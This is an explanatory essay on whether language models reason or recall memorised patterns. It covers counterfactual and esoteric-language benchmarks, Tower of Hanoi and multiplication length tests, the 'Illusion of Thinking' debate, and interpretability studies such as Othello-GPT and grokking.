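Different wrong answers to this sum point to different mistakes. An answer of 89 comes from adding in base 10, the familiar rule, and can't be right because base 9 has no digit 9. An answer of 81 comes from a model that found the right quantity but didn't convert it back to base 9, and 90 comes from one that carried once but failed to carry again. Only the answer of 89 suggests that the model ignored the new rule.

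GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and much worse in other bases, though still well above chance. Wu and colleagues checked that the models had understood the altered rules by asking simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, and the models usually answered correctly. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used. The steps are the same in every base, so a general method of addition wouldn't favour the common ones. But a model that had only a stored base-10 method should have failed nearly every sum that involves a carry. The results fit a general method that is less reliable in bases the model has practised less.

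Later reasoning models have done better but still make mistakes when the rules of a problem change. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues wrote a simple and a hard variation of 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. The original method still worked on the simple variations but not on the hard ones. Compared with the original problems, o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard variations and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Scores fell partly because the new problems were harder, but the researchers also found solutions in which a model had used the old method without checking that it still applied. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of mistake with Ullman's transparent bag of popcorn.

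### Likely and unlikely answers

A model's accuracy can also depend on how ordinary the right answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this with a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding a message means shifting each letter back, whatever the message says, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

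This would happen if the model combined uncertain decoding with an expectation about what people usually write. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct but unusual word over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar word is 100 times as common in that position. The combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. People make this kind of mistake when they proofread and see the word they expected. Using such expectations is sensible with smudged handwriting, but not with a cipher in which every letter is certain.

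McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024). The model decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely ones. Both scores were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them hadn't shrunk. The "embers" are effects of next-token training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text, and further training for reasoning evidently hadn't removed them. But a model can't decode 47% of a set of improbable sentences by guessing what people usually write, so o1-preview must have used a procedure that works on the letters.

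### Ordinary programs in obscure languages

In the most extreme recent test of this kind, models write simple programs in languages that almost nobody uses. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) took 80 tasks, such as adding two integers or sorting a list, which the best models can all solve in Python, and asked for the same programs in five languages whose inventors made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character. A Whitespace program contains only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program is written as a play. Python has more than 300 times as many projects on GitHub as Brainfuck, and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare.

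The models received full documentation for each language, but scored close to zero. The best score was 11.2%, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached in the two-dimensional language Befunge-98 after up to five rounds of corrections based on test results. No model solved anything beyond the 20 easiest tasks. Sharma and Chopra describe this as a collapse of reasoning on material unlike what the models trained on.

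Follow-up work by the same group undermines that description. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) ran models as coding agents that could edit files and test their programs as often as they liked before using one of their three submissions per task. The researchers left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because its programs ran too slowly. The next table compares the two set-ups for the strongest and weakest agents.

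| Language | GPT-5.4, best result from prompting | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, best result from prompting | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4's training text was the same in both experiments, so a lack of examples can't by itself explain the low scores in the first. A model writing a long program without being able to test it was bound to make mistakes, and one mistake is enough to break a program. Tools alone aren't enough for high scores either. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 98.8% of the tasks in Python but still failed nearly all of them in three of the four languages. Agents also scored low in an earlier round on the project's website, EsoLang-Bench, where OpenAI's Codex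 reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck.

The best agents succeeded on Brainfuck tasks largely by writing programs in other languages that generated the Brainfuck code. When Claude Opus 4.6 first tried to add two integers, it wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. Nothing in its instructions suggested this approach. When the researchers forbade such generators, Claude's score fell from 64 out of 80 tasks to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for writing generators, so the advantage came from working in a familiar language.

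Agents that solved the tasks through Python still had to work out Brainfuck's rules and express them in code, because the generator has to produce correct Brainfuck. A human programmer would probably do the same, and turning a new problem into a familiar one is a respectable way to reason. Without generators, the agents scored much higher than the 6.2% from prompting, so they could handle the language directly to some extent, but their scores were well below the same models' scores in Python. Both models depended on familiar material more than a completely general programmer would.

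A description of the right strategy was not enough for weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck tasks on its own and the same number with a written description of the generator strategy. With a small library of working Python parts that contained no solutions, it solved 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library.

### Would people do any better?

People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar problems. In about 1980, French researchers asked primary school pupils a question like "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" About three quarters of the children worked out an age from the numbers. Stella Baruk's book *L'âge du capitaine* (1985) made the experiment famous. The children's mistake is more extreme than subtracting the small kiwis, but both come from the assumption that every number in a school problem is there to be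 used.

Adults behave similarly in a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which ones to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Most choose wrongly. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox found that none of their students solved the abstract version, but nearly three quarters solved a version with the same logic about drinks and drinkers' ages. Doing worse on unfamiliar versions doesn't prove that someone can't reason, because nearly everyone does worse on them.

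A fair comparison would give the same altered problems to people and models, and few of the studies above did this. Zhang and colleagues timed people on old and new school problems, but the Apple researchers did not report testing schoolchildren. *EsoLang-Bench* has no human scores either. One of its authors wrote solutions to most of the tasks, but could test them with an interpreter, as the later agents could.

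Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell compared people with GPT models in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", where the answer is ijkm, and then rearranged the alphabet. People still did well on the altered puzzles, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply. This is stronger evidence than a drop in the models' accuracy alone, because people's results rule out the explanation that the altered puzzles are simply too hard.

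In *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu disputed this conclusion. They argued that the models had trouble counting positions in the rearranged alphabet rather than seeing the analogy. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it was allowed to write and run code. As with Brainfuck, the models seem to have failed because they couldn't carry out the steps reliably. That is still a failure, and people solved the problems without writing code.

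The difficulty of an altered problem can also be hard to judge. In base 10, 27 + 62 needs no carrying, but in base 9 it needs two carries and the answer is written 100. A fairer comparison in base 10 would be 38 + 62, which has the same number of carries and the same written answer. If a model got 38 + 62 right in base 10 but 27 + 62 wrong in base 9, the unfamiliar rule would be a more plausible cause than the number of steps.

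Several influences can act on the same answer, so even with good controls, a partial drop doesn't mean that the model reasons on some questions and recites on the others. Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy separated three of these influences in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), using the letter-shifting cipher with shifts of every size. GPT-4 wrote out its decoding letter by letter. It tended to make more errors on larger shifts, as expected of a procedure that counts along the alphabet and sometimes slips. But accuracy was unusually high for a shift of 13, probably because that is by far the most common version of the cipher on the web. For a given shift, changing only the probability of the message moved accuracy from 26% to 70%.

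## Making the same problem longer

Long multiplication works for numbers of any length, but a memorised table of products covers only the products in it. Researchers therefore test whether a language model has learned a method by making a problem longer while keeping its rules the same. A program can generate such problems at any length and check the answers, so testers don't have to rely on published questions that may have leaked into the training data. When a model fails on a longer problem, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the procedure or made a slip while following a correct one.

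### How small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The player must move all the smaller discs out of the way, move the largest disc, then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so $n$ discs take at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

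The procedure is simple however many discs there are. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

If a model gets each move right with probability $p$ and can't take a mistake back, it solves the puzzle with probability

$$P = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

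| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model completes the 10-disc puzzle about 36% of the time and the 15-disc puzzle almost never. At 99%, its success rate drops from 73% with 5 discs to 8% with 8. On a graph of success rate against number of discs, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed. A sharp drop is therefore evidence that the model lacks a general procedure only if it is sharper than we would expect from the number of moves.

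Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task a model can complete with a given probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy the task can be about 693 steps long, and at 99.99% about 6,931. An improvement that would hardly show on a test of single steps can therefore make the longest manageable task ten times as long.

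### Multiplying longer numbers

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave multiplication problems to models from early 2023. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 was right 59% of the time. Accuracy was nearly perfect for the smallest numbers and fell to nearly zero as they approached five digits.

A constant error rate per step would probably not produce such a steep fall. Long multiplication takes 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 25 for two five-digit numbers. If errors occurred only in these products, 59% accuracy on the shorter problems would mean about 23% on the longer ones. The longer problems also involve more carries and partial results to track, which may have made each step harder.

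The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest of which were four digits by two digits. It answered new problems of these sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when the training examples showed every step, and when the training ran for much longer, which cost $50,000 for the version without written steps. This is strong evidence that GPT-3 hadn't learnt a general method, because the team knew exactly which sizes the extra training covered, and accuracy fell sharply just beyond them.

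Dziri and colleagues think the models matched pieces of calculations from their training. To calculate 7 × 49, for example, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 + 6 = 34 and writes 343. The 34 depends on all the steps before it. For each intermediate result, the researchers checked whether the training examples contained the whole chain of steps leading to it, with the same numbers. They found such chains much more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

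The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they couldn't inspect the model's internals. A general method that works more reliably with familiar numbers would produce the same pattern. Their finding about four-digit by two-digit problems is harder to reconcile with a general method. When the model had not trained on problems of that size, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written working, so the working can't fully explain the answers.

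A model can also get parts of a product right without doing the whole calculation. The product of 437 and 286 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42, and it must start with 8, 9 or 1 because the two numbers start with 4 and 2. Dziri and colleagues found that models often got the first and last digits right when the full answer was wrong. These shortcuts become less useful as the number of digits in the middle grows.

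*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that errors must eventually overwhelm a model on long problems. In a simplified form, let $s_n$ be the probability that the current result is right after $n$ steps, $\varepsilon$ the chance of a new mistake at each step, and $c$ the chance that a step puts an earlier mistake right:

$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1 - s_{n-1})$$

Over many steps, $s_n$ settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. If the model never recovers from a mistake, $c$ is 0 and $s_n$ falls to 0. But if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and $c$ is 1%, $s_n$ settles at about 91%. Dziri and colleagues assume that $c$ is tiny because they count only lucky recoveries. A reasoning model that checks its work could have a much larger $c$, so their argument doesn't establish a limit for all language models.

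### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, some of the Apple researchers behind the problem about small kiwis published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested such reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other models had 25 attempts at each size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

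| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ discs to another peg | $2^n - 1$ | From 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a line, by sliding and jumping | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their agents over a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
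| Blocks World | Restack $n$ blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to $n$ | By 30 blocks |

On the smallest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium ones, the reasoning models were ahead, and on the largest, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point where their scores collapsed, the chains became shorter again, even though most were far below the 64,000-token limit. A model that followed the procedure and made occasional mistakes should write more for a longer puzzle, so accumulated mistakes don't explain the shortening.

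Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt, so that in principle the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that finding the method wasn't the main problem, though the method is so well known that the models probably had it already. The researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping because it is less familiar. But the method they supplied for it was a search that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to find the right moves, which is most of the work.

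With 10 discs, the first mistake typically came around move 100, a tenth of the way through. Shojaee and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the models hadn't run out of space. An error rate of 1% per move would also put the first mistake around move 100 on average. But at that rate Claude would have solved only 73% of 5-disc puzzles, and it solved nearly all of them, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

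Claude also got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the same 1,023 moves as the solution for 10, so a consistent procedure should get equally far on both. But individual runs vary a lot. With a 1% chance of error on each move, the first mistake would come within 50 moves in 39% of runs and after move 100 in 37%. If the difference held across many runs, it would mean that the number of discs affected Claude's accuracy on moves that are the same in both puzzles.

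### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The paper drew wide press coverage, and some critics of AI took it as proof that reasoning models are mere stochastic parrots. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes three main objections.

One objection is that the longest solutions don't fit within the models' token limits. At about 10 tokens a move, a 13-disc solution takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 were allowed. Scoring the models on such puzzles was unfair, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves out everything above 12 discs. But an 8-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model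 wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Cutting answers short could explain the shorter chains of thought and some incomplete answers, but not an illegal move in the middle of a solution.

Lawsen also points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had scored models as failing these puzzles. The revised paper drops them, describing them as less suitable for testing planning without saying they are impossible. The mistake doesn't affect the failures on three pairs, where a solution exists.

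The last objection is that the models can solve the Tower of Hanoi if they don't have to list the moves. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disc solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one may be recall. They are right, but the same few lines solve the puzzle for any number of discs, so a model that can write them has at least stored the procedure in a general form. It therefore seems wrong to say that the model has stored only the solutions to small puzzles.

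### What the replications found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether output limits explained the earlier failures, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and continued from the resulting position. The model still failed consistently from about 8 discs, even with short answers. Accumulated slips could still be the cause, because every move had to be right. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, which doesn't look like the result of occasional slips.

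The results for River Crossing changed greatly when the researchers used only solvable versions. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and no actor is ever without their own agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, the solver has to find one of the very few sequences that work. A longer puzzle is therefore not necessarily harder, and scores on longer puzzles can mix up the effects of length and difficulty.

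Results with newer models are still limited. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and other models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. It again describes a sharp collapse, and attributes it to errors that compound once a solution is too long for the model to keep track of the puzzle's position. This suggests that improving the models changes where the collapse happens but doesn't prevent it.

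### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99, then named the words one at a time and asked for the running total. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps. The list and the instructions were in the prompt, so the model failed to carry out a procedure it had been given.

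The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of the models' earlier answers. The more wrong totals they put in, the more new mistakes the models made, perhaps because next-token training rewards continuing in the style of the text so far. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at step 100 than at the start. The formula $p^n$ therefore overestimates these models' accuracy.

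Reasoning models were not affected by earlier mistakes in this way, and they lasted much longer. When they had to process many words in one answer, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The numbers were random, so the models couldn't have memorised the totals. Adding numbers is easy, but doing it for 2,100 steps on new data takes a procedure that works far beyond a few familiar cases.

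Two papers examine the mistakes themselves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked for the opening moves of a 10-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle and compared accuracy at different lengths with a formula for accumulating random errors. The formula fitted well, and the paper concludes that reasoning isn't what fails. The fit doesn't establish this, because other causes could produce a similar curve. *LEAD* (2026) separates choosing a move from updating the position after it. Most mistakes in Checker Jumping were in the updating, especially when the model had to copy a long row of identical checkers, while most in the Tower of Hanoi were wrong choices of move. "Execution" errors therefore include mistakes in applying a rule to the current position, as well as copying errors.

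### A million moves without a mistake

If slips are the problem, error correction should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on a 20-disc Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a long chain of thought. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

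For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case, the winning answer is right with probability

$$\frac{p^3}{p^3 + (1-p)^3}$$

With $p$ at 99.9%, this leaves about one mistake in a billion moves, and so a 0.1% chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle. The actual run had no mistakes. Without voting, the chance of that would have been practically zero.

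People supplied the strategy and split the task into moves, and a program passed each position to the next call. The experiment therefore shows that even a small model can reliably apply a written rule to one position after another, but not that a language model can plan or manage a long task. The model's error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs grew.

Meyerson and colleagues also ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. If it had lacked the right answer for certain positions, it should have failed on them in both runs, so most of its mistakes were evidently random. The full puzzle had a few exceptions, including one move that took 18 rounds of voting.

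### Does a collapse reveal memorisation?

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing was so hard for the models they tested because the web has few examples with more than a handful of pairs. This is plausible, but Gemini's results count against it as a general explanation. A puzzle with 100 pairs is surely rarer on the web than one with four or five, yet Gemini did better on it.

*A model of errors in transformers* ruled out the simplest kind of recall in the Tower of Hanoi by numbering the discs in random order instead of by size, so that a memorised list of moves would name the wrong discs. Accuracy still declined as the problem got longer, in the way Shojaee and colleagues had reported, so the decline doesn't depend on a memorised list running out.

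In multiplication, by contrast, GPT-3's accuracy fell at the edge of the sizes it had trained on, as you would expect if it were matching templates. If a model follows a procedure but makes mistakes along the way, the point where it fails should depend on the number of steps, and should move when the model can check its work or when something else records the position. The later Hanoi results mostly fit this pattern, though the shrinking chains of thought and the aimless back-and-forth moves do not. A model that fails at 8 discs may still have a method that works for 20, but a user who needs all 255 moves of the 8-disc puzzle to be right can't rely on it without checks.

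## What happens inside the model

In the tests described so far, the tester changes the question and compares the answers without examining how the model computes them. Pfungst could study Hans only in this way, but anyone who has a language model's parameters can record every number it computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and let the calculation continue. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single answer involves millions of them, and none is labelled with what it represents.

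### Probes, interventions and circuits

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. The list from the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Researchers have three main methods for finding out what the lists from earlier layers represent.

The simplest is a probe, a small separate program that tries to read a feature from the activations. To check whether a model registers the language of a passage, a researcher runs it on thousands of passages in known languages, saves the activations, and trains the probe to predict the language from them. A linear probe computes

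$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $W$ is a table of adjustable weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, one for each language. If the probe is right about new passages, the activations contain the information.

The model may not use that information, though. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The probe, rather than the model, may also compute the feature from raw information that any network would pass along, so researchers run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

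An intervention tests whether the model uses the feature. The researcher changes the activations so that they indicate a different language, leaves everything else alone, and lets the model finish. If the output changes to fit the new language, the model was using the feature. The researcher has to predict a specific change, because damaging a network at random will also change its output.

The third method traces a circuit, the chain of features that leads from the prompt to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of part of the model out of 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features affected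 one another and the output. The resulting diagram describes the copy, so they checked it by intervening in the original model.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

The best-known study of this kind uses Othello, a board game in which each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. This can happen to a disc many times after it is played, and a list of moves doesn't record its current colour.

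Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model received no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the next move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

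To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it couldn't have memorised was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. But these probes had an extra layer, and linear probes, which lack it, misclassified at least 20% of squares. This raised the suspicion that the probes with the extra layer were computing part of the board state themselves rather than just reading it from the network.

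In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why linear probes had failed to identify black and white discs. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. "Mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so working out a disc's colour requires combining whether it is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Linear probes worked when the researchers trained them to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty".

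Li and colleagues' intervention shows that Othello-GPT uses this board. They picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read a different state there:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the board they wanted, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading $p(x)$ is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit in each later layer because the network otherwise tended to restore the original board from the list of moves. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and extra moves.

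The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the network's predictions before the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Othello-GPT can't have picked up the right moves for these boards from its training games, because the boards never appeared in those games.

The result holds for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. Other researchers have found similar representations in models trained on chess.

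### Local rules and impossible maps

Othello-GPT represents the board internally, but it may not have the rules of Othello in any compact form. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, reported that the model works out the board with a large number of local rules. One such rule might apply only when a player has just moved to A4 and certain squares beside it are occupied, whereas a person who knows Othello uses one rule about trapped discs for the whole board. This finding concerns how the network works out the board and doesn't weaken the evidence that the network uses it.

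A more serious objection is that good predictions can hide a bad model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

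The proportion of legal next moves is therefore a weak test, though less so in Othello, where an untrained network nearly always fails it. Vafa and colleagues propose two other tests, both based on longer sequences. The first checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The second takes two sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible in only one of them.

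Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in the data. The networks' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. Their activations also appeared to encode the taxi's current position. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' performance broke down when they were forced to take detours.

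Othello-GPT passes the same tests when trained on random games, but not when trained on championship games. The championship training set had only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million in the random one, and good players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches. A network may need many varied examples before its model of the world is coherent.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined what a network does when it has to learn something new from a few examples. A network that has learned the state of the board should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same board and differently if they don't. The Othello models instead tended to group boards by their legal next moves. That is reasonable to learn from a task that only requires legal moves, but it doesn't identify the board, because different boards can have the same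 legal moves.

The same paper describes a network trained on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions for other planets implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed from one sample of solar systems to another. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation.

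I find the taxi result more damaging than the planetary one. Kepler could predict a planet's elliptical path without any idea of gravity, and a network trained only to predict positions doesn't need one either. But a taxi driver does need a map, at least when a street is closed.

Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers increasingly use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense. The definition doesn't require general laws, and a network that could produce a taxi's current position might satisfy it without having a coherent street map.

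### How a memorised table became a rule

Memorisation can also be an early stage of learning a rule. The clearest case is a small network that learned to add on a clock. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues used a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest.

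| Training steps | Sums in the training set | Other sums |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,400 | Errors disappear | Nearly all wrong |
| About 1,400 to 9,400 | Right | Still mostly wrong |
| About 9,400 to 14,000 | Right | Errors disappear |

A tester who stopped after 2,000 steps would have correctly concluded that the network had memorised its training examples. The late improvement is called "grokking", and Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI had described it the year before.

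Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the network's parameters. The network places each number on a circle, as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours is a turn of 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, or 60 after a full turn, which is 2 o'clock. The network represents the angles by their sines and cosines and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

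$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $w$ is $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The score for each possible answer $c$ is then a weighted sum of terms of the form

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each term is largest when $c$ is the right answer. With a single value of $k$, some wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right one 1, a gap too small to be reliable. The network used five values of $k$, and no wrong answer comes that close on all five.

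The researchers confirmed this account by removing the five components from the network's calculation, after which it did no better than guessing. Removing all the other components slightly improved its performance. They also found that the trigonometric method developed between training steps 1,400 and 9,400, well before it had any visible effect on the test sums. The sudden improvement came when the network lost its memorised answers.

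The network stopped relying on stored answers because training penalised large parameters, and storing thousands of separate sums requires larger parameters than using one rule. Other networks have learned a somewhat different geometric method for the same task.

Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* suggests that large language models learn in the same way, starting with a lookup table and replacing it with a circuit once they have enough examples. That may be true of some skills, but the clock experiment is weak evidence for it. The small network was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, while a language model is trained on most of its text only a few times and has many other things to learn.

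### How larger models add

Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic much less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several open models, including Llama 3, answer short sums directly. The models relied mostly on a small share of their neurons (individual units of the network). Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit, and made the answers that fit the pattern more probable.

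An invented example shows how such hints can combine. For 47 + 38, one neuron might favour answers between 80 and 90, another odd answers, and a third multiples of five. Only 85 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum. This hurt the models' performance on that sum more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums.

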